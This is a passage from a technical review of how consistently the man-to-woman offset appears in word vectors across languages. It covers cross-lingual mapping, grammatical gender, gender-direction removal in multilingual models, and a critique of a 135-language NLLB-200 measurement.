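| Czech | 61.5 | 91.1 | 54.6 |
| Croatian | 57.4 | 71.1 | 57.2 |

Superlatives give the clearest evidence of transfer between languages. Czech offsets do better than Spanish ones on English superlatives, which wouldn't happen if "worst" were just the nearest permitted neighbour of "bad". The Czech and Croatian offsets must therefore be contributing a direction that is useful in English. Brychcín and colleagues attribute the Spanish and Italian failure to the way these languages use surrounding words to separate comparatives from superlatives. The results for capitals are much less informative, because high scores from nearly every language could reflect either a shared direction or easy questions.

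The family column is the relevant one for "man" and "woman". Spanish offsets did slightly better on English questions than English offsets. The gap was larger on Czech questions, where Spanish offsets solved 43.1% and Czech offsets 35.6%, and the directly translated pairs can't fully explain it. Perhaps the Czech space has a usable gender direction but the Czech word pairs give a noisy estimate of it. The high scores for family pairs are encouraging, though all six languages are Indo-European and none is a distant relative like Hindi.

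### Agreement created by the fitting

Fitting a map between two spaces can by itself make their offsets agree, if the words being tested are in the dictionary used for fitting. Suppose that both spaces are pure noise, with 300 random numbers per word. After a least-squares fit on n word pairs (at least 300), mapped dictionary words have an average cosine of about √(300/n) with their supposed translations, and offsets between them agree to about the same degree. The cosine is 1 for 300 pairs, 0.55 for 1,000, 0.24 for 5,000 and 0.12 for 20,000. For words outside the dictionary, it averages zero.

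The words used to test offsets should therefore be left out of the dictionary. Brychcín and colleagues do not mention removing the analogy words, and words like "son" and "queen" would be among the 20,000 most frequent. The calculation suggests the inflation was small with a dictionary that large. But fitting the map on a few hundred words and then measuring the man-to-woman offset on the same words would give an almost worthless result.

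Holding words out of the data used to fit the map doesn't make offset consistency independent of word alignment. If a good map puts "man" and "woman" very near their translations, the consistency of the man-to-woman offset across the two languages mostly follows from that alignment and adds little evidence about the relation.

### When a linear map can exist

Peng and colleagues proved that only an affine map can preserve every analogy, and the idea behind the proof is short. Let f be the map that takes each point of the first space to its counterpart in the second, and suppose that f(b) − f(a) = f(d) − f(c) whenever b − a = d − c.

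1. Define g(x) = f(x) − f(0), so that g(0) = 0.
2. Since x − 0 = (x + y) − y, the points 0, x, y and x + y form a parallelogram. The map preserves it, so g(x) = g(x + y) − g(y), or g(x + y) = g(x) + g(y).
3. Repeated addition gives g(nx) = n·g(x) for whole numbers n, and from there the same rule for fractions. If g is continuous, the rule holds for all real numbers.

If the function f(x) − f(0) preserves addition and scaling, it is multiplication by a matrix M, so f(x) = Mx + b, where b = f(0).

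The proof assumes continuous spaces in which every point has a counterpart, but a vocabulary is a finite set of points, and there is usually no word at x + y. The proof also needs exact parallelograms. A real vocabulary may contain none, in which case even a highly nonlinear map trivially preserves all of them. For actual embeddings, the theorem is best read as describing the ideal case. The closer two spaces come to encoding the same analogies everywhere, the better a linear map can fit.

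To test this, Peng and colleagues built a dataset of five kinds of analogy in twelve languages and compared how well a linear map fitted with how well the languages' vectors encoded the analogies. The correlations ranged from 0.58 to 0.96, in the predicted direction. I would expect most of these correlations to appear even without the theorem, however, for

 two reasons. The team scored the fit on the same words it had used for the fitting, so the score includes agreement that the fitting created. And it measured the encoding of analogies by each language's accuracy on its own analogy questions, which doesn't establish that two languages encode the same analogies. More training text would improve both measures at once.

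Other evidence suggests that linear mapping between spaces works better over short distances. Nakashole and Flauger (2018), in *Characterizing Departures from Linearity in Word Translation*, fitted separate linear maps to different neighbourhoods of the same space. The farther apart two neighbourhoods were, the more their maps differed, so no single matrix fitted the whole vocabulary. Mapping might therefore preserve the offset between two nearby words well, but not the offset between two distant ones.

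### Whether distant languages have spaces of the same shape

A rotation can match two spaces only if they already have the same shape, which researchers call isomorphism. Søgaard and colleagues tested for this by linking each word to its nearest neighbours and comparing the resulting networks across languages. The networks for the ten most frequent English nouns and their German translations did not match. Of ten random samples of frequent English nouns and their Spanish translations, only one matched. The test is strict, since a single swapped neighbour breaks the match, and even closely related languages that a linear map handles well failed it.

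Their results on translation attracted more attention. Their method needs no dictionary. It trains W until a classifier can't distinguish mapped source words from real target words, then refines W with the Procrustes formula. For comparison, they fitted W on a crude dictionary of words with identical spelling in both languages. The table gives the percentage of words translated correctly.

| Language pair | No dictionary | Identically spelled words |
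| --- | --- | --- |
| English–Spanish | 81.9 | 82.6 |
| English–Hungarian | 45.1 | 46.6 |
| English–Turkish | 32.7 | 39.2 |
| English–Greek | 0.1 | 43.0 |
| English–Finnish | 0.1 | 28.0 |
| English–Estonian | 0.0 | 31.5 |
| Estonian–Finnish | 29.6 | 24.4 |

Finnish had 12 million words of training text, against 363 million for Spanish. But a Finnish corpus of 1.7 billion words still gave 0% without a dictionary, so the team concluded that the amount of text could not explain the failure. The zeros exaggerate how badly the spaces match, because much of the problem was an unreliable search for the map between them. The crude dictionary lifted all three failing pairs to between 28% and 43%, and the dictionary-free method did as well on them as on Turkish in about one run in ten.

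Two years later, in *Are All Good Word Vector Spaces Isomorphic?* (Vulić, Ruder and Søgaard, 2020), the same three researchers attributed much more of the mismatch to the data. In most comparisons, the languages least like English also have the smallest Wikipedias, so the two causes are hard to separate. To separate them, the researchers trained Spanish vectors on samples as small as 1.3 million words, about the size of the Amharic or Yoruba Wikipedia. They then mapped these vectors to English with an orthogonal map and a real dictionary that excluded their English–Spanish test words. Spanish vectors trained on little data were as hard to align with English as those of Quechua, an unrelated language with a very different structure. Stopping the training early also made the spaces harder to match.

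They then compared Spanish with Basque, an unrelated language spoken in the same region, so that the two Wikipedias would cover similar topics. The score was the mean reciprocal rank, which gives a word 1 if its correct translation is the nearest candidate, 0.5 if it is the second nearest, and so on. Spanish initially scored 0.291 higher than Basque, and 0.129 higher after the team controlled for factors such as corpus size, topics and word endings. Under similar controls, Spanish and Galician scored about the same, and so did Bengali and Tamil, which belong to different language families.

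A little over half of the Basque gap therefore came from things other than the basic structure of the language, and some of the gap remained. The Spanish experiment shows that poor data alone can ruin a match, but not that poor data is the cause in every case. The earlier Finnish result doesn't settle the matter either, because the test on the large corpus used the unreliable dictionary-free method.

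*IsoVec* (2022) describes mapping between spaces as effective for closely related languages with good text from matching domains, and introduces training objectives that give some control over how similar in shape two spaces become. The shape of a space therefore depends partly on how it was trained. When two separately trained spaces fail to match, the mismatch may have little to do with how speakers of the two languages organize concepts. A match on held-out words is better evidence about how they do, because nothing in separate training pushes the spaces together.

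### Training a multilingual model on analogies

If preserved analogies and similarly shaped vector spaces tend to occur together, training a model on analogies should make its languages match better. Garneau, Hartmann and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Analogy Training Multilingual Encoders* with mBERT, which already represents its languages in one space. They drew 78,000 analogies, such as "London is to England as Berlin is to Germany", from the database Wikidata, each in the same 11 European languages. Before the extra training, mBERT's accuracy on analogies fell in all 11 languages as the items in an analogy got farther apart, as it does for static word vectors.

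For each analogy, the team computed v₁ − v₂ + v₄ from mBERT's vectors and adjusted the model to bring the result closer to the correct item v₃ than to the nearest wrong one. Average accuracy on the analogies rose from 27.0% to 38.3%, and to 41.7% when the training text also included alternative names and short descriptions.

Translation improved even though it was not the training task. Without any map, the correct Spanish translation was among the ten nearest candidates for 17.8% of English words before training and 42.6% after. Finnish, the only non-Indo-European language of the 11, gained least, from 7.0% to 10.5%. Two measures of mismatch between the language regions also fell, one from 0.66 to 0.48. Sentence retrieval improved slightly on average, even when the average included languages without any analogy training.

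These gains fit the theory, but there is a simpler explanation. The model was trained on the same people, places and organizations in 11 languages, and many of their names are spelled the same way in several of them. That exposure alone might bring the languages' vectors closer together. Comparing the trained model with the original mBERT can't separate this effect from that of the analogies, but training on the same items with shuffled analogies could.

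### Models trained on a single language each

Contextual models, which are newer than static word vectors, may also develop similar spaces when trained on different languages. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) compared three BERT models of the same design, one trained only on English, one only on Chinese and one only on French. They mainly studied brain activity in people listening to *The Little Prince*, and they used the same story to compare the models.

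They aligned the three translations into 1,649 sentences and averaged the word vectors in each sentence. For each pair of languages and each layer, they fitted a rotation on half of the sentences. They then applied the rotation to the other half and computed the correlation between the two languages in each of the 768 dimensions. As a baseline, they repeated the procedure with untrained models.

The average correlation was 0.115 above the baseline. It rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers, then fell to 0.116 in the last. English and French were generally more similar to each other than either was to Chinese. The correlation ignores each language's average vector, so a language shift cannot affect it. It compares the differences between sentences in one language with the corresponding differences in the other.

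This agreement is weak, but the test probably underestimates it. A rotation in 768 dimensions has nearly 295,000 adjustable parameters and was fitted on only 825 sentences, so some of the mismatch on new sentences is probably fitting error. Professional translators had worked to preserve each sentence's meaning, however, which biases the test somewhat toward agreement. The agreement cannot come from the fitting, because it was measured on held-out sentences, or from shared training text, because the three models had none. But the test compared differences between whole sentences of a children's book. Each difference combines many relations, so an overall correlation of 0.115 is compatible with a man-to-woman offset that agrees closely across the three models or one that doesn't agree at all.

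## The gender direction in multilingual models

"Man" and "woman" are an awkward pair for comparing languages. Languages mark gender in different ways, and the words often have meanings that their translations lack. Both differences change the offset, whether or not the relation between a man and a woman is the same everywhere.

### What the offset contains besides the relation

Linguists distinguish natural gender, the sex of the person or animal a word refers to, from grammatical gender, which sorts all nouns into classes that determine the forms of articles and adjectives. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for annotating gender in translations, classifies English as a language with mostly genderless nouns and pronouns that show sex, and Slavic and Romance languages as having gendered nouns. Grammatical gender need not follow sex or agree between languages. For example, German "Mädchen"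 (girl) is neuter, and the word for "sun" is masculine in French and feminine in German (Schröter and Basirat, 2025, *Universal Patterns of Grammatical Gender in Multilingual Large Language Models*).

Grammatical gender enters word vectors through neighbouring words. Spanish masculine nouns tend to follow "el" and feminine nouns "la", as Williams, Blasi and colleagues (2019) note in *Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems*, so a model trained on neighbouring words learns this difference. In an Italian example from *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (2019), the masculine word for "century" scores +0.073 on the direction from "lei" (she) to "lui" (he), and the feminine word for "soup" scores −0.079, though neither has anything to do with men or women. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic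 word embeddings* (2020) reports that these grammatical associations are larger than those that come from a word's topic.

The offset from Spanish "hombre" to "mujer" goes from a masculine noun to a feminine one as well as from male to female. Danish merged its masculine and feminine into a single "common" gender, which includes the words for both "man" and "woman", so grammar adds nothing to the Danish offset. If the relation contributes 2 units along one axis and Spanish grammar contributes 1 unit along a perpendicular axis, the Spanish offset (2, 1) and the Danish offset (2, 0) have a cosine of 0.89, although the relation is identical in both. Another language with the same grammatical component as Spanish would match it perfectly. Grammar can thus lower the agreement between some languages and raise it between others.

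In English, "she" and "her" are among the words that best distinguish the contexts of "woman" from those of "man". Turkish uses "o" for "he", "she" and "it", and Bengali also uses the same pronoun for both sexes. In these languages the man-to-woman offset has to come from other neighbouring words, so it may be shorter or lean towards different topics. Researchers also can't use pronouns to find a gender direction in these languages, as they often do in English.

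A third complication is that some of these words have extra meanings. French "femme" means both "woman" and "wife", but the usual word for "husband" is "mari", not "homme". The French offset therefore partly reflects marital status. German "Mann" and "Frau" can also mean "husband" and "wife", so the marital sense largely cancels in the subtraction. English "man" and French "homme" can also mean "person", which affects the offset as described earlier.

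Rabinovich, Xu and Stevenson (2020), in *The Typology of Polysemy*, measured how similar the translations of single words are across languages. They mapped the fastText vectors of 35 languages into one space, leaving their test words out of the dictionaries used to fit the mapping. For each concept, they computed the average cosine between its translations and the centroid of those translations. The score was 0.766 for "daughter" and 0.572 for "edge". Concepts with more senses had less similar translations, even after adjusting for word frequency and length. Among kinship terms, "aunt" and "uncle" were less alike across languages than the words for parents, siblings and children. The study compared word positions, so it is only indirect evidence about offsets. An extra sense shared by both words of a pair would lower these scores without affecting the offset.

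### Taking grammar out of the gender direction

A single pair such as man/woman gives a noisy estimate of the gender direction, so researchers usually combine several. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016), Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues combined pairs such as she/he and woman/man into one concept direction for gender in English.

*Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender* (Zhou, Shi and colleagues, 2019) estimated two directions in Spanish and French fastText vectors. The semantic direction is the main axis of the differences between pairs such as "hombre" and "mujer". The grammatical direction best separates about 3,000 masculine common nouns from 3,000 feminine ones. This direction predicted the gender of unseen nouns with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French.

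The cosine between the two directions was 0.389, an angle of about 67 degrees. Grammar therefore makes up about 15% of the squared length of the semantic direction. To remove it, Zhou and colleagues subtracted the overlapping component:

d_s = d − (d · g) g

Here d is the original semantic direction and g is the grammatical direction, both of length 1. Most Spanish nouns for objects lay near zero on the corrected direction, while the masculine and feminine forms of occupations stayed on opposite sides, with the feminine forms farther from zero. A gender direction therefore remains after the grammatical part is subtracted. However, the noun lists included words like "woman", so the subtraction may have removed a little too much.

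Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, avoided this problem by using only inanimate nouns, nearly 6,000 in each of the two languages. They placed each noun in ten neutral sentence templates and ran the sentences through mBERT, XLM-R, the Spanish model BETO and the French model CamemBERT. They defined the grammatical gender direction as the average vector of the masculine nouns minus the average vector of the feminine nouns.

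Removing the grammatical gender direction closed 96% to 99% of the gender gap between nouns not used to estimate it. For 100 pairs of occupation words, such as "actor" and "actriz", 76% to 92% of the gap remained, including 78% in Spanish and 77% in French for mBERT. The paper describes this measurement in two conflicting ways. The reported numbers make sense only if words were projected onto a separate semantic gender axis, because the other description projects them onto the removed direction, which gives zero for every word. On that reading, grammar accounts for a minority of the contrast between words for men and words for women, as it did in the static vectors.

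### One language's direction applied to another

In *Debiasing Multilingual Word Embeddings*, Bansal, Garimella and colleagues (2021) tested whether the gender direction of one language could serve for another. They mapped fastText vectors for English, Hindi, Bengali and Telugu into a common space with bilingual dictionaries, and estimated a gender direction for each language from 15 to 21 word pairs such as father/mother. They then tried to remove gender from about 90 to 110 neutral words per language, such as "judge" or "heavy", using another language's direction.

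The score is the average relative change in a neutral word's component along its own language's direction. It is 1 if the borrowed direction removes that component completely and 0 if it has no effect.

| Direction removed | English words | Hindi words | Bengali words | Telugu words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 1.0 | 0.143 | 0.137 | 0.038 |
| Hindi | 0.105 | 1.0 | 0.083 | 0.023 |
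| Bengali | 0.345 | 0.126 | 1.0 | 0.075 |
| Telugu | 0.049 | 0.054 | 0.157 | 1.0 |

Bansal and colleagues concluded that the four gender directions are substantially different, which the numbers support, but the score is a rough gauge of how different. If w is a neutral word and b₁ is the borrowed direction, removing b₁ leaves

w′ · b₂ = w · b₂ − (w · b₁)(b₁ · b₂)

The relative change is therefore (b₁ · b₂) × (w · b₁)/(w · b₂). The first factor is the cosine between the two gender directions, which is the same whichever one is removed. The scores for English and Bengali still differ, at 0.137 one way and 0.345 the other, because the second factor depends on the neutral words. A few words with a tiny component along b₂ can dominate the average.

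A low score may mean that the languages represent gender differently, that the map between the spaces is poor, or that 20 pairs are too few to estimate a direction reliably. Telugu, which has the lowest scores, is also the language whose dictionary the team had to build with Google Translate. Bansal and colleagues did not compare directions estimated from two separate sets of English pairs, which would have shown how much of the disagreement arises within one language.

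Grammar explains only part of the pattern. English and Bengali, the two languages the team calls gender-neutral, had the best match, and Hindi and Telugu, which it calls gender-rich, had the worst.

As a remedy, they pooled ten pairs from each language and removed the four main directions of the pooled set. They then used held-out pairs to measure how unequally neutral words relate to male and female words. For English vectors mapped onto Hindi, this measure was initially 0.013. It was 0.015 after removing directions estimated from English alone, 0.010 with Hindi alone and 0.007 with the pooled set. The pooled set did best in all twelve combinations of languages, so each language's pairs evidently contributed something that the others lacked.

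### The effect of the alignment target

The measured gender content of a language also depends on which other language it is mapped onto. Zhao, Mukherjee and colleagues (2020), in *Gender Bias in Multilingual Embeddings and Cross-Lingual Transfer*, measured bias with 257 occupations in English, Spanish, German and French. For each occupation, they computed the distance from the masculine form to words like "he" and from the feminine form to words like "she". The score is the average absolute difference between these two distances, so it is 0 if they are equal for every occupation.

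English scored 0.083 in its own space, 0.064 after mapping onto Spanish and 0.063 after mapping onto French. Spanish scored 0.080 in its own space, 0.089 after mapping onto English and 0.063 after mapping onto German. All these changes were statistically significant.

Each bias score compares only words of the same language, so an orthogonal map could not have changed it. Either the maps stretched the spaces or some other processing step changed the vectors. The score therefore depends on the alignment target and the map as well as the language.

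Zhao and colleagues suggest that mapping onto a language with grammatical gender lowers the bias. Their Turkish result doesn't fit this well. Turkish has no grammatical gender, yet mapping English onto it lowered the bias score to 0.059, more than mapping onto any of the three gendered languages did. Translation accuracy was only 53% for Turkish, compared with around 80% for the other languages, so a poor map may have blurred the difference between male and female words.

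Comparisons of the man-to-woman offset across languages should use several target spaces or a model that doesn't need mapping.

### Gender subspaces in multilingual BERT

In *Analyzing Gender Representation in Multilingual Models*, Gonen, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2022) studied mBERT using short biographies from the web, about 256,000 in English, 43,000 in French and 47,000 in Spanish. They represented each biography by averaging mBERT's last-layer vectors over the whole paragraph. The biographies were not translations of one another, and each person's gender was inferred from names and pronouns.

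A linear classifier trained to predict gender in one language and applied unchanged to another was almost as accurate as a classifier trained on that other language. On English biographies, the French classifier scored 98.1% and the English one 99.3%. On French, the English classifier scored 96.0% and the French one 97.5%. On Spanish, the English classifier scored 84.0% and the Spanish one 86.0%.

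Next they tried to remove gender, using a method called iterative nullspace projection.

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Its weights form a direction w, which one scales to length 1.
2. Replace every vector x with x − (x · w)w, so that nothing remains along w.
3. Train a new classifier on what is left, which yields another direction, and repeat.

They did this 100 times in each language. The resulting directions span that language's gender subspace, which has at most 100 of mBERT's 768 dimensions. Finally, they removed one language's subspace from another language's vectors and trained a new classifier to see whether it could still predict gender. The table gives its accuracy in per cent. Always guessing the more common gender would score 53.7% in English, 71.5% in French and 72.6% in Spanish.

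| Biographies | Nothing removed | English subspace removed | French subspace removed | Spanish subspace removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 99.3 | 53.7 | 97.6 | 98.1 |
| French | 97.8 | 95.1 | 71.4 | 94.9 |
| Spanish | 85.7 | 82.8 | 82.6 | 72.5 |

Removing a language's own gender subspace reduced the classifier to chance level, while removing another language's gender subspace lowered its score by at most three points. So gender removal does not transfer between languages, although gender prediction does.

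The two results are compatible. Prediction needs only one good shared direction, but removal works only if every useful direction is shared, because the fresh classifier can use whatever is left. Removal can therefore fail even when the overlap is large.

Gonen and colleagues measured the overlap between the English and French gender subspaces by keeping only the part of the English vectors that lies in the English gender subspace, then removing the French gender directions from it. The remaining variance was well above zero but lower than after removing a random subspace of the same size, so the two subspaces overlap partly, and more than expected by chance.

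The three highest cosines between English and French directions were between the two first directions (0.777), the two second directions (0.597) and the two third directions (0.453). The average absolute cosine over all 10,000 English-French pairs was 0.037, close to the roughly 0.03 expected for random directions in 768 dimensions. The languages share the early directions, which predict gender best.

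If the main gender directions of many languages all had cosines of 0.777 with one another, their average cosine with the centroid would be about 0.88, higher than Mathewson's average of 0.84 for word pairs in NLLB-200. Even with offsets this consistent, removing one language's gender information might leave another's almost untouched, as it did here.

The directions come from whole biographies, so they reflect pronouns, first names and adjective endings as well as words like "man" and "woman". They are also directions that help a classifier, so they may differ from the offset between two particular words.

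### Repeating the removal test on newer models

In *Iterative Multilingual Spectral Attribute Erasure* (2025), Shao, Ziser and colleagues ran a related test on mBERT, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They found the direction most strongly associated with gender in English biographies and removed it from the vectors of German and French ones. They then measured the difference, in percentage points, between how often a classifier correctly identified men's and women's professions.

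| Model | Biographies | Gap before | English direction removed | Own-language direction removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mBERT | German | 27.6 | 23.1 | 27.3 |
| mBERT | French | 22.8 | 22.0 | 19.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | German | 26.8 | 27.0 | 21.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | French | 25.0 | 25.1 | 19.3 |
| Mistral-7B | German | 23.3 | 23.6 | 23.3 |
| Mistral-7B | French | 23.1 | 21.7 | 18.2 |

The Llama results agree with the 2022 result. The gender direction from the language itself reduced the gap by more than five points, while the English direction had no effect. The pattern was similar for French in the other two models. For German, the language's own direction had almost no effect in either of those models, and the English direction worked better in mBERT.

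In Llama, the English direction reduced the gap on English biographies by only 0.7 points, so there was little effect to transfer to other languages. The gap also depends on the profession classifier, and a language can lose gender information without its gap shrinking. These results make it unlikely that newer models have merged the gender directions of different languages, but they are weaker evidence of separate directions than the test on mBERT.

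Editing a model also has mixed results across languages. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) edited models using prompts in one language and tested them in another. Stereotyping fell across languages, and German prompts worked best for both German and Czech. However, prompts in the test language worked better for balancing the model's male and female references.

### Noise, grammar or usage

Across these studies, languages share a few strong gender directions, and each language also has some of its own. These language-specific directions could come from noisy estimation, from grammar, or from how people write about men and women in that language.

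Noise cannot fully explain the poor match between English and French gender directions in mBERT. Removing the English subspace reduced gender prediction on English test biographies to chance, which would not have happened if the directions had only fitted accidents of the training data. Individual directions may still be unstable, because after the first few, each classifier is trained on the weak gender signal that remains. Later directions estimated from two halves of the English data might match each other as poorly as English and French ones do. Measuring the cosine between these estimates would show whether they do. Noise is a more serious possibility in the study of Indian languages, where each direction is estimated from about 20 word pairs.

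In the removal test, French and Spanish did not share more with each other than with English, as they should if grammar were the main source. Removing the French subspace left Spanish accuracy at 82.6%, and removing the English one left it at 82.8%. For French biographies, removing the Spanish or English subspace had nearly identical effects. French and Spanish might still encode grammar in different directions, since their endings and articles differ.

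Other work suggests that mBERT also represents grammar in partly the same way across languages. Schröter and Basirat trained classifiers to predict the grammatical gender of nouns in seven Indo-European and Afro-Asiatic languages and tested each classifier on the other languages. The classifiers transferred best between languages with similar gender categories, and family relationship mattered less. Stańczak (2024), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, found that mBERT and XLM-R each use partly the same neurons for a grammatical category across 43 languages, with less overlap for categories that have more possible values.

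Grammatical gender is related to meaning. Williams and colleagues compared the genders of everyday inanimate nouns in 18 languages with the nouns' meanings, taken from word vectors in five languages without grammatical gender, including Turkish and Korean. The correlation was significant in 55 of the 90 language pairs. One therefore can't assume that the part of the gender direction shared across languages reflects meaning and the language-specific part reflects grammar.

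The evidence on usage is less direct. In *What an Elegant Bridge* (2024), a language model described nouns with adjectives, and a classifier learned to predict each noun's grammatical gender from English translations of the adjectives. After training on nine languages, the classifier predicted gender better than chance in a tenth language. Some associations with masculine and feminine nouns are therefore common to several languages, which is again evidence against treating usage as purely language-specific. *EuroGEST* (2025) tested 24 models for gender stereotypes in 30 languages, but Xiao and Li object that its labels treat grammatical gender as if it were social gender.

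Differences between the biographies may account for some of the language-specific part in mBERT. Gonen and colleagues collected them separately in each language, and men make up 54% of the English set but more than 70% of the other two, so names and professions probably differ too. Using translations of the same biographies would hold the content constant. First removing a direction estimated from inanimate nouns, as Xiao and Li did, would take out much of the grammatical gender signal. Any language-specific part that remained after both steps would be more likely to reflect a real difference in how the model represents gender.

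Part of the language-specific component might also just reflect a mismatch in how the languages' vectors are arranged. In *Debiasing Multilingual LLMs in Cross-lingual Latent Space*, Peng, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on translated TED talks to bring the English, French, German and Dutch vectors of the language model Aya-expanse into a closer common space. Bias removal transferred between languages significantly better in that space than in the model's own. This suggests that some directions that look specific to one language have counterparts in the others that a comparison in the model's original space misses.

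## The first measurement across 135 languages in NLLB-200

Earlier studies of gender directions each covered only a handful of languages, and several depended on a map between separately trained spaces. In March 2026 Mathewson posted the first version of a paper that measured the man-to-woman offset in 135 languages inside one translation model, NLLB-200, so it needed no map. A revised version, posted in November, compares related words with control pairs such as "tree" and "red". The average score is 0.84 in both versions.

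### The model and the word list

*No Language Left Behind* (Costa-jussà, Cross et al., 2022) describes how Meta built NLLB-200 to translate directly between any two of 202 languages, a total of 40,602 directions. The project was aimed at languages with little training data. The team classed 150 of the languages as low-resource, meaning that each had fewer than a million public sentence pairs with any other language on the list.

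The largest NLLB-200 model has 54.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The team also released smaller models, including one with 600 million parameters that it trained to imitate the largest (distillation). In the March introduction, Mathewson gave the model's size as 3.3 billion parameters, but in the methods section he named the distilled 600-million model. The dimensions fit the smaller model, since Mathewson's word vectors have 1,024 numbers and come from an encoder with 12 layers. The 3.3-billion model has 24 encoder layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers, according to *Memory-efficient NLLB-200* (2022).

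*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) presented Meta's successors to NLLB-200, which build on the language model Llama 3 and translate from about 1,600 languages. Mathewson's scores come from a small model of the older design, and he notes that the larger NLLB-200 models still need testing.

The words come from a list that the linguist Morris Swadesh developed in the 1950s to estimate how closely languages are related. He looked for concepts that practically every language has a word for, such as "water", "hand", "louse", "man" and "woman". His final list has 100 entries, and Mathewson's version has 101. Languages seldom borrow words for these concepts, which helps because a loanword like "radio" looks much the same in dozens of languages, and an encoder could give it similar vectors because of its spelling alone. But the words on the list are also common and have well-established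 translations, so a translation model should align languages best on words like these.

### From a word to a score

The procedure for one word pair has five steps.

1. Put a language's word for "man" into the sentence "I saw a {word} near the river."
2. Run the sentence through the encoder, with a tag that identifies the language.
3. Take the last layer's vectors for the pieces of the inserted word and average them, which gives one vector of 1,024 numbers.
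4. Do the same for "woman", and subtract the vector for "man".
5. Repeat this in all 135 languages and compute the offset consistency, the average cosine with the centroid offset.

Mathewson's two versions differ on the first step. In March he wrote that he translated the sentence into each language, so a Spanish input would have been something like "Vi a una mujer cerca del río". In November he wrote that he put the foreign word into the English sentence, which gives "I saw a mujer near the river", and he listed the mixture of languages as a limitation. On his companion website, *Probing Conceptual Universals in a 200-Language Neural Translator*, the methods section mentions a translated sentence, but the worked example keeps the English "I drink {water}" and replaces only the last word.

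The March measurement probably used the English sentence too, since the mean, range and highest-scoring pair are identical in the two versions. That would be very unlikely if the sentences had changed in 134 languages.

An encoder mixes information from the whole sentence into each word's vector. If the surrounding words are the same English ones every time, they influence all 135 vectors for "woman" and make them more alike than the words alone would. Subtracting the vector for "man" removes only the part of that influence that is the same for both words. For example, the English sentence may push words that mean both "woman" and "wife" towards the first sense in every language, which would make the offsets agree better. A translated sentence would instead bring in each language's own grammar. Spanish has "un hombre" but "una mujer", so the article would add grammatical gender to the offset.

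The English sentence also produces some strange inputs. The Hausa word for "woman" is "mace", so the Hausa input is "I saw a mace near the river", and only the language tag indicates that "mace" means a woman and not a weapon. Mathewson's pairs also include I/we and eat/drink, which don't fit the slot in any language.

The directions along which the vectors vary most could also be raising the offset consistency scores. Mathewson removes the top three when he computes word similarities, but his formula for offset consistency uses uncorrected vectors. Removing just one lowered the average similarity between translations from 0.72 to 0.59.

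### The scores and the language families

Scores for the 22 word pairs ranged from 0.70 to 0.94, with fire/water the highest. According to the website, a score above 0.8 is a sign that a relationship is universal across languages, and man/woman, for example, is consistent in every language family.

Scores differed between language families, with Indo-European and Turkic languages more consistent and Niger-Congo and Tai-Kadai languages more variable. *Probing Conceptual Universals in a 200-Language Neural Translator* interprets low scores in a family as a possible sign of "culture- or family-specific encoding", but the data can't rule out more ordinary explanations.

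Indo-European is the largest family in NLLB-200, so it has the most influence on the centroid offset. Suppose that ten related languages have identical offsets, and an eleventh, unrelated language has an offset at 60 degrees to theirs. The ten then score 0.997 in cosine similarity to the centroid offset, while the eleventh scores 0.57 only because it is outnumbered. If the family scores use the centroid offset of all 135 languages, as the website's description suggests, Indo-European languages have this advantage. Giving each family equal weight in the average would remove the advantage.

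The family results are also based on very different numbers of languages. Costa-jussà and colleagues list only three Tai-Kadai languages, Lao, Shan and Thai, so one unusual language could make the whole family look variable.

The amount of training data is another possible explanation. Most of the African languages that Mathewson calls Niger-Congo are low-resource, and in November he reported an average consistency of 0.89 for 40 high-resource languages and 0.80 for the other 95. Poorly learned words would produce noisier offsets regardless of how speakers think about men and women. But most Turkic languages are also low-resource, and they scored well. Perhaps their close relationship helps, since a model can apply what it learns about Turkish to Turkmen. Mathewson also warns that the model splits words into more pieces in some scripts and languages than in others, and that averaging the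 pieces can add noise. He left out six languages as outliers for this reason, which probably raised the average score a little.

### What 0.84 means for two languages

Offset consistency is higher than the cosine between two languages' offsets. If the languages deviate from the average independently, one can calculate the cosine for any two of them.

Write D for the length of the centroid offset (the centroid separation) and p for the length of a language's own deviation from it. In a space with 1,024 dimensions, independent deviations are nearly at right angles to one another and to the centroid offset. By Pythagoras, each language's offset then has length √(D² + p²), and its cosine with the centroid offset is

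D / √(D² + p²)

For two languages, the only thing their offsets have in common is the centroid offset, so their dot product is D². Dividing by the two lengths gives

D² / (D² + p²)

This is the square of the first expression, so a cosine of 0.84 with the centroid offset corresponds to a cosine of 0.84² ≈ 0.71 between the offsets of two languages.

| | Cosine with the centroid offset | Angle | Cosine between two languages | Angle |
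| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fire/water (highest) | 0.94 | 20° | 0.88 | 28° |
| Average of 22 pairs | 0.84 | 33° | 0.71 | 45° |
| Lowest pair | 0.70 | 46° | 0.49 | 61° |

Related languages tend to deviate in similar ways, so their deviations are not independent. If all offsets have the same length, the average over all pairs of languages is still about 0.71, but related pairs score higher and unrelated pairs lower. Unrelated pairs are probably only slightly below the average, because they make up most of the pairs. In a subset of 88 languages that Mathewson compared with historical data, 82% of the pairs came from unrelated families. If related pairs averaged 0.85 in this subset, unrelated pairs would have to average about 0.67.

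A cosine of 0.67 or 0.71 is far above chance, since two random directions in 1,024 dimensions typically have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. Still, the match is looser than the 0.84 figure suggests.

### How much comes from word alignment

Training rewards NLLB-200's encoder for placing translations close together. If it does this well, the offset between any two words will be similar across languages, so random directions are the wrong comparison for a translation model's offsets.

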